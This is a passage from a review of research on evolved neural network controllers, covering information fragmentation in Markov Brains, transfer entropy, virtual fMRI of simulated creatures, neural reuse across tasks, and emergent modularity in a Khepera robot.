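Bohm and colleagues first applied fragmentation to a pure memory task. At each step, a Markov Brain with eight memory neurons received a random 0 or 1. Its five outputs had to repeat the values from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. During evolution, networks mastered the shortest delay first and the longest last. Of 250 runs, each lasting 40,000 generations, 100 produced a perfect network.

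The researchers describe four of these networks in detail. In the simplest, each value passed unchanged from neuron to neuron, and a single neuron predicted each output. In another, a single neuron also predicted each output, but some memory neurons combined and separated values along the way. The other two networks each had one output with higher fragmentation, which took two neurons to predict in one network and three in the other.

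The output that needed two neurons was the exclusive-or of neurons *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>7</sub>, so it was on when exactly one of them was on:

| *m*<sub>2</sub> | *m*<sub>7</sub> | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. For each value of *m*<sub>2</sub>, the output is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. Neuron *m*<sub>2</sub> and the output each have 1 bit of entropy and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for *m*<sub>7</sub>. The two neurons together have 2 bits of entropy. Adding the output creates no new combinations, so the joint entropy of all three is still 2 bits. The pair's mutual information with the output is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, which is all of the output's entropy.

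Bohm and colleagues call this encryption, because it works like a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key. Either neuron can count as the message and the other as the key. In this network, the key was the next value in the input. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are two successive values and ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, the delay works as follows:

| Step | *m*<sub>6</sub> | *m*<sub>2</sub> | *m*<sub>7</sub> | Output |
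|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*<sub>1</sub> | | | |
| 2 | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> | | |
| 3 | | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub> | |
| 4 | | | | *x*<sub>1</sub> |

At each step, *m*<sub>2</sub> copies the previous value of *m*<sub>6</sub>, and *m*<sub>7</sub> combines the previous values of *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>6</sub>. The output then combines *m*<sub>7</sub> with *m*<sub>2</sub>. Because *x*<sub>2</sub> appears twice, it cancels out, leaving *x*<sub>1</sub>. The encryption has no benefit for this output, because if *m*<sub>7</sub> copied *m*<sub>2</sub> and the output copied *m*<sub>7</sub>, the value would arrive at the same time and use the same neurons. Evolution kept the roundabout version because it scored just as well.

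A researcher who recorded one neuron at a time would conclude that neither *m*<sub>2</sub> nor *m*<sub>7</sub> contributed to this output. Lesions would show that both do, because silencing either one reduces the output's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Bohm and colleagues describe such pairs as common in evolved Markov Brains but do not report how many of the 100 perfect networks had them.

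### Catching blocks without a lasting record of them

Bohm and colleagues also evolved agents on a harder version of block-catching, with blocks two, three or four units wide. The agents had to catch two-unit blocks, avoid four-unit blocks, and catch three-unit blocks only if they were moving right, so they needed to distinguish both size and direction.

The researchers then looked for facts about the block in the memory neurons of three Markov Brains with perfect scores. They expected incomplete information at the start of a trial, while the agent was still observing the block. But even in the last quarter of the trial, the memory neurons held incomplete information about many of these facts, such as the block's size. In the simplest of the three networks, they held complete information only about which way to move.

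Bohm and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The agent may move in a way that stores information in its surroundings, where its sensors can pick it up again. Or the network may choose an action and then lose the information it based that choice on. In the simplest network, no information flowed from the sensors to the motors in the last quarter of the trial, which favours the second explanation for that stage. The networks may also have relied on distinctions that the researchers had not listed.

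Bohm and colleagues traced the flow of information using fragmentation matrices for successive time steps. For each memory neuron and output, they found the sets of sensors and memory neurons that perfectly predicted its next state and had no superfluous members. They then drew an arrow from every member of those sets to that neuron or output, and used the number of arrows to measure how complex the flow was.

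Information flow was simpler late in the trial. In the most complex of the three networks, signals took up to five time steps to get from the sensors to the motors over the whole trial. In the last quarter, they went directly or through a single neuron, and two neurons that had sent signals to each other now sent them in only one direction. The wiring stayed the same, but the network used less of it. Bohm and colleagues explain that the agent must first gather and combine sensor readings, but later only has to carry out its decision.

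However, the comparison favours this result, because any set of neurons that predicts something perfectly over whole trials also does so over the last quarter. The smallest sufficient set for the last quarter therefore can't be larger than the one for whole trials. Comparing the last quarter with the first would be a fairer test. The evidence is strongest for the simplest network, in which three of the four sensors stayed off throughout the last quarter and the fourth was on for only one of the six block types.

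### Does a complex flow have a cost?

Perfect networks differed greatly in the complexity of their information flow, so Bohm and colleagues tested whether mutations harmed the more complex ones more. They made 100 mutants of each perfect block-catching network and divided the mutants' average score by the original's. Among both Markov Brains and plain recurrent networks, those with more arrows in their information-flow diagrams lost a larger share of their score.

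Part of the fragility of complex Markov Brains may come from having more gates, and therefore more genes for mutations to hit. The recurrent networks all had the same number of genes, so this cannot explain their losses. Bohm and colleagues suspect that fragmented and encrypted information is inherently more fragile. They also speculate that encryption may help a population adapt when its environment changes. They tested neither idea, and the link between complexity and fragility is a correlation.

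An earlier experiment suggests that some kinds of complexity protect a network. In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) evolved Markov Brains to tell which way a stimulus moved across two light sensors. They took 75 networks that did this perfectly and removed their gates one at a time, calling a gate essential if the score fell and redundant if it did not. The networks had between two and ten essential gates, averaging 4.82, and an even larger number of redundant ones.

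Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues then designed a simple, perfect motion detector by hand and let 100 populations evolve from it. The circuits became more complex, although their performance could not improve. Most also became less sensitive to damage, though some became more sensitive. The researchers measured sensitivity as the average loss in performance from removing one gate, multiplied by the number of gates, which gives the total loss over all single-gate removals. Adding an idle gate doesn't change this total, so a decrease means that some gates had become backups for others. The researchers suggest that high mutation rates favoured such backups.

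The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of complexity. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues counted gates, including spare ones that can take over a function. Bohm and colleagues counted the arrows needed to explain a network's activity. Spare gates can protect a network from mutations, while a longer chain of necessary steps gives mutations more ways to disrupt it.

### Can recordings reveal the route?

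Bohm and colleagues could record every neuron at once, but neuroscientists usually can't. They often analyse neurons in pairs, using a measure called transfer entropy. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from neuron *X* to neuron *Y* is

$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}\,|\,Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1}\,|\,Y_t, X_t)$$

It measures how much the present state of *X* improves a prediction of *Y*'s next state, compared with a prediction from *Y*'s present state alone. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, first calculated it for all 16 logic gates with two inputs and one output. With random inputs, the gates fall into three groups:

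| Type of gate | Entropy of the output | Transfer entropy from the two inputs | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one input | 1 bit | 1 and 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "And" (on if both inputs are on) | 0.81 bits | 0.31 and 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 and 0 bits | 1 bit |

Transfer entropy is correct for the six gates that depend on one input or none. It misses 0.19 bits for each of the eight gates of the "and" type, and all of the information for exclusive-or and its opposite. How much this matters depends on which gates evolved networks contain.

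Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved Markov Brains for motion detection and for sound localisation, in which the network had to use the delay between two ears to tell which of five directions a sound came from. They removed the gates one at a time to find the essential ones, then used the gate table to estimate how many bits per network transfer entropy would attribute correctly and how many it would get wrong. The estimates were 3.31 and 1.33 bits for motion detectors, and 3.95 and 2.39 bits for sound localisers.

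These estimates assume that every gate receives random inputs, which isn't true in a working network. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami therefore also calculated transfer entropy from recordings of the networks at work. They counted any transfer entropy above zero as a link, then compared these links with the true ones, which they worked out from each network's wiring and logic.

| Average per network | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
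|---|---|---|
| Perfect networks in 100 runs | 98 | 71 |
| Gates | 7.92 | 9.14 |
| Essential gates | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| True links detected | 6.8 (73.1%) | 10.1 (78.7%) |
| False links reported | 19.0 | 45.1 |

The measure found most of the true links, but only about a quarter of the links it identified in motion detectors were real, and less than a fifth of those in sound localisers. Some false links ran backwards, from a later neuron to an earlier one. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 18.5% look low only because most pairs of neurons have no link.

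The measure missed links because of encryption, and it found false ones mainly because it had too little data. A motion detector can receive only 16 different inputs, which gives 64 snapshots of its activity, and a sound localiser yields 20. With so few snapshots, the activity of unrelated neurons often matches by chance. Recording for longer would not help, because the networks are deterministic and would repeat the same activity. Looking further back in time would produce fewer false links but miss more true ones.

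The conditions were otherwise ideal, with no noise and a complete recording of every neuron. Neuroscientists work with noisy, incomplete recordings, although larger systems can supply more varied data. Researchers still use the measure despite its limits. For example, *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* applies it to both evolved and conventionally trained networks.

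### Information that is present and information that is used

*R*, fragmentation and transfer entropy are all calculated from recordings of an undisturbed network, so they can detect information that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose one neuron stores the size of a block, and a second neuron copies it but sends no signals to the rest of the network. Removing the second neuron would not affect behaviour, but that neuron can still have an *R* of 1 bit, because *R* excludes only information available from the sensors.

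Bohm and colleagues encountered a similar problem. In their most complex block-catching network, two sets of three nodes each perfectly predicted the next state of neuron *m*<sub>4</sub> in the last quarter of a trial. Both sets included *m*<sub>4</sub> itself and the same sensor, but the third member was a second sensor in one set and neuron *m*<sub>7</sub> in the other. Either the second sensor or *m*<sub>7</sub> could be driving *m*<sub>4</sub> while the other merely mirrored it. The wiring can sometimes rule out a candidate, but here both had connections to *m*<sub>4</sub>. Changing the state of *m*<sub>7</sub> while leaving the second sensor alone would show whether *m*<sub>7</sub> had any influence.

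Recordings and lesions therefore answer different questions. The table compares four neurons in a network that has to report a random 0 or 1:

| Role of the neuron | Information it gives alone | Effect of silencing it |
|---|---|---|
| Only carrier of the value | 1 bit | Output falls to chance |
| One of two interchangeable carriers | 1 bit | None |
| Copy that sends no signals | 1 bit | None |
| Half of an exclusive-or pair | 0 bits | Output falls to chance |

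Recording one neuron at a time would miss information that two neurons encode as an exclusive-or, because neither neuron's activity reveals it alone. Some neurons carry information that the network can also get from other neurons, while others hold a copy that the network never uses. In both cases, recording the neuron shows the information and silencing it leaves behaviour unchanged, so the two tests cannot distinguish these cases unless the researcher silences neurons in combination.

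## Do different behaviours use different neurons?

An agent with several behaviours could use separate neurons for each or the same neurons for all. Researchers have investigated this in two ways. Some present an agent with different events and record which neurons respond to each. Others evolve a small network to perform two behaviours and compare its activity between them.

### Virtual fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects which regions of a living brain become more active when a person does or perceives something. Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen (2021), in *Spontaneous modular NeuroEvolution arising from a life/dinner paradox*, applied the idea to evolved networks, and they later named the method virtual fMRI. It has four steps:

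1. The researchers hold the agent still in an empty arena, so that its own movements cannot change what it senses.
2. They switch a stimulus on and off several times for equal periods and record every hidden neuron at each time step.
3. For each neuron, they compare the readings with and without the stimulus using a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the readings and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. If the difference is statistically significant, the neuron gets a mark for that stimulus.
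4. They repeat this with other stimuli and group the neurons that have the same marks.

The researchers call these groups modules. "Response groups" is a more accurate name, because the neurons in a group need not be connected to each other or serve a common function.

### Predators and opponents

In the 2021 experiment, simulated creatures had to cross an arena to reach food. In most trials a predator, a harmless clone of the creature, or both patrolled the far side. A creature scored −*e* if the predator touched it, 1 − *d* if it failed to reach the food and 1 + 9*e* if it succeeded, where *e* is its remaining energy (from 0 to 1) and *d* its distance from the food. A creature could therefore avoid the predator by keeping away, but it would score little.

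Godin-Dubois and colleagues evolved 50 populations with ES-HyperNEAT and tested the best creature from each. They presented the clone alone, the predator alone, and the two in alternation. They assigned a neuron to the predator group only if it responded to the predator in both tests with a predator. They also divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of neurons in the network, to correct for the number of statistical tests. Even so, 43 of the 50 creatures had a predator group.

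In one very cautious creature, 57% of the neurons belonged to the predator group. The predator was red, so the researchers cut the connections that carried red light to the group. The creature then headed for the food, and the predator caught it. When they instead cut the connections that carried noise to the group, the creature did better than before. Another creature, which had no predator group, behaved almost the same whether it met the predator or the clone.

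The researchers cut the same connections in all 43 creatures and measured the activity of the predator group. In the arena, only the loss of noise changed this activity significantly overall. When the researchers held the creatures still and presented the predator directly, the loss of noise and the loss of red light each changed it significantly. Tested individually, 35 creatures reacted to the loss of noise and 16 to the loss of red light.

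These lesions provide more evidence than recording alone, but across the population they mainly show where the predator group gets its input. Testing whether the group produces caution would require silencing the group itself and measuring how often the predator catches the creature.

Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen (2023), in *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, used the method on 192 creatures whose bodies and networks had evolved together for fighting. The stimuli included touch, injury, the sight of allies and opponents, and the sounds they made. The researchers again adjusted the threshold to account for network size. Between 50% and 60% of the creatures tested with a particular ally or opponent had neurons that responded to the sight of it. For touch, the range was 29% to 46% across the four versions of the experiment. The method found no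 response groups in 23% of the networks.

Two of these creatures show why a group's label can mislead. In the first, the "ally" and "opponent" groups both became more active when an opponent's green forearm covered three cells of the creature's retina. Both groups seem to have helped the creature judge distance by responding to the colour and apparent size of a body part, rather than simply recognising an ally or an opponent.

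The second creature had neurons that responded to touch and pain, but these responses contributed nothing to its fights in the final generation because no opponent hit its main body. Godin-Dubois and colleagues see it as an advantage of controlled testing that it can find abilities a creature no longer uses. However, virtual fMRI alone cannot distinguish these abilities from ones the creature depends on.

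The fighting study also scored each network for modularity. Each neuron added 1/3 to the score for each of the three senses it responded to. A network in which every neuron responds to all three therefore gets the highest possible score for its size, so the score measures how responsive the neurons are rather than whether they divide the senses between them.

### Two robots that have to communicate

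*Specialization or Generalization* (Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen, 2024) tests most directly whether different behaviours use different neurons. In its experiment, two identical robots were in separate arenas. One, the sender, could not move and saw a single object, either red or blue. The other, the receiver, saw one object of each colour and had to touch the one that matched the sender's. The robots could hear each other, so the sender could indicate the colour with its voice.

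Two colours and two arrangements of the receiver's objects gave four cases. A receiver that ignored its partner would act the same way whichever colour the sender saw, so it could be right in at most two cases. Getting three or more right therefore requires information from the sender.

Godin-Dubois and colleagues ran evolution 50 times, with populations of 200 for 1,000 generations. Fitness included a bonus for saving energy, and long connections, active neurons, movement and sound all used energy. The runs reached two correct cases after a median of 13.5 generations, and most reached three within 100. Only 46% solved all four, after a median of 479 generations. In 76% of runs, the final networks had between four and eight neurons, while about half of the others had more than 300.

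The researchers tested the best robot from every run with 12 stimuli in four classes:

| | As the sender experiences it | As the receiver experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | One object, red or blue (2 stimuli) | Two objects, in either order (2 stimuli) |
| Sound | The partner's voice in each of the four cases (4 stimuli) | The partner's voice in each of the four cases (4 stimuli) |

Each stimulus came on for 50 time steps and went off for 50, three times. A neuron belonged to a class if it responded to any stimulus in that class.

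Specialisation by sense was common, with some neurons responding to sight in both roles but not to sound, or the reverse. Specialisation by role, in which neurons respond to both the sights and the sounds of one role only, was rare. However, 72% of the networks had a group of neurons that responded to all four combinations of sense and role. These networks tended to have higher fitness, although the researchers could not tell whether the group was the reason.

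To measure how far the two roles used different neurons within one sense, Godin-Dubois and colleagues calculated

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{number of neurons that respond in exactly one role}}{\text{number of neurons that respond in at least one role}}$$

Suppose five neurons respond to what the sender hears and four to what the receiver hears, and three of these respond to both. Then six neurons respond in at least one role, and three of them respond in only one, so the separation is 0.5. For sight, separation ranged from 0 to 1 across the networks. For hearing, half of the networks had a separation of 0, meaning the same neurons responded in both roles.

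### How much does a response show?

The 2024 results depend heavily on how the researchers counted responses. The two earlier studies corrected the significance threshold for the size of the network. The 2024 study describes the same kind of test but mentions no correction for the number of neurons or for the 12 stimuli.

If the threshold was 0.05 and the tests were independent, a neuron that responded to nothing would still fall into a visual class 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²) and a sound class 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). It would fall into all four classes about 0.03% of the time. False positives from uncorrected tests therefore cannot explain why 72% of the networks had a group that responded to everything.

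More seriously, the test treats all 300 readings from a neuron as independent, but successive readings are usually very similar, especially when the input is constant. If each period counted as a single reading, there would be only three with the stimulus and three without, and the smallest possible *p*-value would be 1 in 20. The test also doesn't measure the size of a response. A neuron whose activity always rose from 0.500 to 0.501 would get a mark, as would one that always rose from 0 to 1.

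Pooling the stimuli makes neurons look more general than they are. A neuron with a 50% chance of responding to each of the 12 stimuli, independently, would respond to at least one stimulus in every class 49% of the time. Among four such neurons, at least one would respond to all four classes in 93% of networks. If a neuron had to respond to every stimulus in a class to count, as the 2021 study required for the predator, the 49% would fall to 0.02%.

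Small networks also make shared neurons likely. In most of the 2024 networks, the neurons connected directly to the inputs, and a neuron with connections from both eyes and ears will usually respond to both. Godin-Dubois and colleagues did not report testing random networks of the same size, so we can't tell whether evolution favoured general neurons or whether a small, densely connected network would contain them anyway.

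The evidence for specialisation by sense is stronger, because pooling makes neurons that respond to only one sense harder to find. But the visual and auditory inputs are at different positions in the network, and ES-HyperNEAT bases connections on position. Some of this specialisation may therefore come from the encoding rather than from selection for a division of labour.

The finding about roles is the least certain. The two robots were clones, so both heard the same kind of voice through the same input neurons, and it is not surprising that the same hidden neurons responded to it in both roles. The researchers also presented sights and sounds separately. A robot could recognise its role from a combination of the two, and this test would have missed a neuron that responded only to that combination.

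One-sided tests can also miss neurons that control behaviour. The 2021 study looked for neurons that became more active, and the later studies also used one-sided tests. The command neuron in Ruppin's foraging agents switches off when the agent eats, so a test for increased activity would not link it to food, even though it controls what the agent does next.

### A map of an excavation controller

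Thangavelautham, Law and colleagues (2017) matched neurons to behaviours instead of stimuli in an evolved controller for digging robots (*Autonomous Multirobot Excavation for Lunar Applications*). Teams of simulated bulldozers had to dig an area to the depths given in a blueprint and dump the soil around that area. Every robot in a team had the same network and could sense only its immediate surroundings and the matching part of the blueprint.

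The network has two kinds of neurons. Motor neurons vote for 12 simple actions, such as moving forward or lowering the blade. Decision neurons receive the sensor readings and release simulated chemicals, somewhat like the gases in GasNets. Only the motor neurons where the chemical concentration is highest can act, so the decision neurons select which part of the network controls the robot.

The simple actions did not reveal much about what a robot was doing. Thangavelautham and colleagues therefore defined more complex behaviours as combinations of sensor readings and actions. They then looked for neurons that were active at the same time as these behaviours in a controller with a fitness of 0.99 out of 1:

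| Behaviour | Correlated decision neuron |
|---|---|
| Freeing itself when stuck | 6 |
| Levelling the ground | 31 |
| Avoiding obstacles | 48 |
| Cutting into the soil | 55 |

Most of the other neurons were dormant. Decision neuron 2 switched on and off at regular intervals, and the researchers suggest that it synchronises the others.

The evidence for this apparent division of labour is a set of correlations in one controller. The behaviours are partly defined by sensor readings, and decision neurons receive those same readings. A neuron that copied the robot's "stuck" sensor would therefore correlate with the robot freeing itself, even if it had no influence on how the robot did so. Thangavelautham and colleagues also suggest that several groups of neurons share each behaviour and can compensate for damage to one another. Silencing neuron 6 and measuring how often the robots stayed stuck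 would test both possibilities.

The network's design also encourages this kind of division, because it includes neurons dedicated to switching others on and off. When the researchers evolved controllers without this chemical selection, fitness fell to about the level of networks evolved with NEAT. The switching mechanism therefore helps evolution solve the task, but the result is little evidence of whether a network without it would divide its behaviours in the same way.

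### One network evolved for several behaviours

Small continuous-time recurrent neural networks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can evolve one network for two behaviours chosen in advance. Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008) did this for walking and chemotaxis, which means moving towards the source of a chemical, in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network Evolved for Two Qualitatively Different Tasks*. The network had a different body for each task, but its weights and other settings stayed the same. Candadai and Izquierdo also describe a 2013 study by Williams and Beer, in which one network performed different tasks with different motor systems. Differences in feedback from the environment drove the network to behave differently in each task.

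Most agents of this type evolved to perform a single action, but Agmon (2014), in *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, evolved one that could switch smoothly between several. Its actions required it to coordinate different sensors, effectors and regions of the network, so a network can use some of its parts differently for different actions. The agent in a related model (Agmon and Beer, 2014) had separate sensors for different stimuli but used the same motor system for the resulting behaviours.

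In all these models, some part of the body differed between behaviours, and this could account for much of the difference in behaviour. Candadai and Izquierdo therefore gave their agent the same sensors and motors for both tasks.

### Three levels of neural reuse

The agent had two tasks. In one, it had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines, and in the other, it had to move left and right to balance a pole attached to its centre. It saw the falling objects and the pole through the same seven rays of vision, and it received no signal for which task it was doing. Its fitness was the product of its two scores, so it could not make up for failing one task by excelling at the other.

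Candadai and Izquierdo distinguish three levels at which two behaviours can share a network. Sharing at the second or third level requires sharing at the level before it.

| Level | What the behaviours share | Result in the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Neurons and connections | Fully shared |
| Autonomous dynamics | States the network settles into when its input stays constant | Partly shared |
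| Transient dynamics | Changing activity while the agent behaves | Shared during part of two behaviours |

**Structural reuse** means the behaviours use the same neurons and connections. The smallest networks that could do either task alone had two interneurons, and so did the best agent that could do both. This agent scored 95.8% on the falling objects and 95.4% on the pole, compared with about 98.5% for the best specialist in each task. Since each task needs two interneurons and the agent has only two, Candadai and Izquierdo conclude that it uses both in each task.

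The two tasks are different problems. Agents evolved only for balancing did no better than random agents at sorting circles from lines, and agents evolved only for sorting did just slightly better than random agents at balancing.

However, the researchers chose the smallest network that could do both tasks, so it had too few neurons to use separate ones for each. The result shows that two behaviours can share all their interneurons, but not that evolution tends to produce this sharing when more neurons are available.

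**Reuse of autonomous dynamics** concerns attractors, the states or patterns of activity that a network settles into if its input does not change. For example, a single neuron with no connection to itself follows the equation τ *dy*/*dt* = −*y* + *I*, so with a constant input *I* of 2, its state *y* always settles at 2. If a circle in one position and a pole at one angle both produce that input, the circle task and the pole task share that attractor.

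Candadai and Izquierdo found their agent's attractors by fixing an object's position relative to the agent and letting the network settle from many starting states. For each constant input, the network always settled into the same resting state. Some of these states were identical for circles, lines and the pole, while others occurred in only one task.

**Reuse of transient dynamics** means that the changing activity itself is the same. Sharing an attractor does not guarantee this. If the neuron in the example starts at 0, its state after one time constant τ is 1.26, but if it starts at 3, its state is 2.37, even though it is approaching the same attractor in both cases. This transient activity matters because a moving agent's input may change long before its neurons have settled.

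In the best agent, the activity of the interneurons and motor neurons was almost identical during one phase of catching a circle and one phase of balancing the pole, so you couldn't tell from them alone which task the agent was doing. The agent kept the circle on ray 1, at the edge of its view, and the pole near ray 3, close to the centre. These rays have different connection weights to the interneurons, but the total input they received was the same in both phases.

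The difference came from what the agent had done earlier in each task. When a circle fell, the agent first moved until the circle was on the outer ray. When it balanced the pole, it first brought the pole to the centre. After that, keeping an object on one ray required the same activity in both tasks. Whether the network serves one function or two during this phase therefore depends on whether an observer describes the behaviour as "keeping an object on one ray" or as "catching" and "balancing".

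This comparison also shows that virtual fMRI can miss differences and similarities that appear only while the agent is moving. When researchers hold an agent still and give it a steady stimulus, the network has time to settle, so the recordings mostly reflect its attractors.

Candadai and Izquierdo analysed these dynamics in only one agent, the best of 100 runs. That agent shows that reuse at all three levels is possible, but not how often it evolves.

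### When can one network compute many functions?

*Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, a 2026 paper by Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, examines what one evolved network needs to perform many functions. The functions are logical operations, so there is no body or environment. In the main experiments, the network has two inputs, one hidden layer of about ten neurons, and one output. It must compute five functions with the same weights: AND, OR, exclusive-or (XOR), and the opposites of the first two, NAND and NOR.

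| Number of inputs that are on | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A neuron that adds the two inputs computes AND if its threshold is about 1.5 and OR if it is about 0.5, so changing the threshold is enough to switch the same neuron between them. XOR is harder because the output has to rise and then fall as the sum increases. A single neuron with a function that only rises, such as tanh, can't do this, but a single neuron with a sine function can, and so can several tanh neurons together.

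Claret and colleagues gave the network a different signal for each task, modelled loosely on the chemicals that alter how neurons respond in a brain. The output of a hidden neuron is

$$\sigma(p)\, f\big((g + 5p)\,h + 5p\big)$$

where *h* is the neuron's weighted input, *g* its normal sensitivity and *f* its response function, such as tanh or sine. The value *p* depends on the task's signal and on the neuron's evolved sensitivity to it. A change in *p* alters how strongly the neuron responds to its input, moves its threshold, and scales its output through σ(*p*). The researchers could also change *f* between tasks. They set the signals by hand and produced NAND and NOR by inverting the network's output for AND and OR, so the hidden layer had to support only three different computations.

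The table shows how often the network learned all five functions. An indirect genome generates the network's wiring, as in HyperNEAT, while a direct genome lists the weights.

| Response function | Signal differs between tasks? | Hidden layers | How the weights were found | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Yes | 1 | Evolution, indirect genome | 0% |
| Tanh | Yes | 1 | Evolution, direct genome | 76.7% |
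| Tanh | Yes | 2 | Evolution, direct genome | 100% |
| Tanh | Yes | 1 | Gradient descent | 100% |
| Sine for XOR, tanh for the rest | Yes | 1 | Evolution, indirect genome | 100% |
| Sine for XOR, tanh for the rest | No | 1 | Evolution, indirect genome | 0% |
| Sine | Yes | 1 | Evolution, indirect genome | 100% |

The failed runs with tanh stopped improving at three of the four XOR input patterns correct. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, found a solution in the same kind of single-layer network. So the network could represent all five functions, and the difficulty was evolving the right weights.

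In Claret and colleagues' experiments, the evolved networks needed the task signal to separate AND from OR, but they did not need to switch response functions, because using sine for every task or adding a second layer of tanh neurons also worked. These results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that neither the signal nor switching functions is sufficient alone.

Switching helped on harder problems. In 15 further comparisons, switching succeeded in 42.4% of runs and sine alone in 26.9%. But when the task was fitting smooth curves, tanh alone succeeded in every run, switching in 43.3% and sine alone in 6.7%. The best choice depends on the functions the network has to compute.

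The networks could also learn only a limited number of functions. Single-layer networks with an indirect genome learned six logical functions in every run, but never seven or more when they used sine only for the XOR type and tanh for the rest. Networks with two hidden layers and a direct genome learned eight.

An outside signal identified the task in all these experiments, but the agent that caught circles and balanced a pole had none. Claret and colleagues point out that an agent with a body might have other ways to change a problem, such as turning to face a different direction.

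Their experiments also don't show whether the five functions use the same neurons. The factor σ(*p*) can nearly silence a neuron in one task and leave it active in another, and a large shift in a neuron's threshold can hold its output almost constant. Two functions could therefore share every weight in the network but depend on different neurons. Calculating each neuron's contribution to each function separately, as in the lesion studies, would show how much the functions overlap in the neurons they use.

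## Does evolution produce modules, and do they match behaviours?

In Candadai and Izquierdo's agent, two behaviours shared every neuron of a small network. Larger networks have room to divide into modules, which researchers have studied in two ways. Some build modules into a controller and let evolution determine when each acts. Others start with unstructured wiring and look for conditions that make modules appear.

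### A robot that clears an arena

Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, fitted a gripper to a Khepera, the miniature two-wheeled robot that Pasemann and colleagues also used. The robot had to pick up five small cylinders in a walled 60 by 35 cm arena and drop them outside it. Six distance sensors at the front detected nearby objects, and a light barrier in the gripper detected whether it held anything. Four outputs set the two wheel speeds and triggered fixed routines for picking up and releasing cylinders.

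The task requires opposite responses to very similar sensor readings:

| Gripper | Object ahead | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Cylinder | Approach |
| Empty | Wall | Avoid |
| Full | Cylinder | Avoid |
| Full | Wall | Approach |

This is the exclusive-or pattern again. Even if a single sensor's readings differed clearly between walls and cylinders, a wheel neuron that only adds up its inputs could not respond correctly in all four cases. Real walls and cylinders produce only slightly different readings, which makes the task harder. However, a robot can change its readings by moving, so simple networks could partly solve the task.

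Nolfi compared five kinds of network:

| Network | Numbers in the genome |
|---|---|
| Sensors connected directly to outputs | 32 |
| One hidden layer of four neurons | 52 |
| Two extra outputs that feed back as inputs | 60 |
| Two modules, one for an empty gripper and one for a full one | 60 |
| Two competing modules for each output | 128 |

In the last network, each module consists of two neurons that receive all seven sensor readings. One computes a value for the motor, and the other, the selector, determines whether the module gets control. Every 100 milliseconds, the module with the more active selector sets the motor's speed. Suppose the selectors of the right wheel's two modules are at 0.7 and 0.4, and their output neurons are at 0.2 and 0.9. The first module gets control, and its 0.2 becomes a speed of −6 on a scale from −10 to +10. If a small change in the readings lowers the first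 selector to 0.3, the second module takes over and the speed jumps to +8.

Nolfi fixed the number of modules and the rule by which they compete. Evolution set the weights, which determined which modules the robot used and when. He evolved each kind of network ten times in simulation, with populations of 100 over 1,000 generations. Robots earned points for every cylinder they dropped outside, and far fewer for picking one up. Robots carrying a cylinder rarely met another, so they did not evolve to avoid one until Nolfi placed a new cylinder in front of them after each pick-up.

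At generation 199, the networks with competing modules scored significantly higher than the other four kinds. By generation 999, the only significant difference was that the simplest networks were worse than the rest. The differences were clearer on the physical robot, where seven of the ten best controllers with competing modules cleared the arena without a mistake, compared with one or two of ten for each of the other kinds.

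Competing modules did better than the division Nolfi had chosen, between an empty and a full gripper. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity, because the network with competing modules also had more than twice as many adjustable parameters as any other. Comparing it with a non-modular network of the same size would have been fairer.

### No module for approaching or avoiding

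An observer would probably divide the robot's behaviour into searching for a cylinder, approaching it, avoiding walls, carrying the cylinder to a wall and releasing it. Nolfi looked for modules that matched behaviours like these and found none. One of the most successful robots used a single module for the left wheel and one for each gripper routine. It used both available modules only for the right wheel, and both were active in every phase, including when the robot sensed nothing.

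To find out what these two modules did, Nolfi divided the situations the robot could meet into 14,400 cases, combining 180 directions and 20 distances to an object, two kinds of object, and an empty or full gripper. He worked out which module would control the right wheel in each case. One module controlled the wheel when an object was within about 30 mm and within about 100 degrees of straight ahead, and it ran the wheel backwards almost every time. The other ran it forwards. The region in which the first module had control was much larger for walls than for cylinders.

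The first module's role is therefore roughly to reverse the right wheel when something is close in front, a movement that several of the observer's behaviours need. Nolfi explains the mismatch by distinguishing distal from proximal descriptions of behaviour. A distal description uses an observer's terms, such as "approach" and "avoid", for the result of a long series of movements, while a proximal description gives the robot's response to each sensor reading. Because the distal description also depends on the robot's body and surroundings, a simple set of responses can look complicated to an observer.

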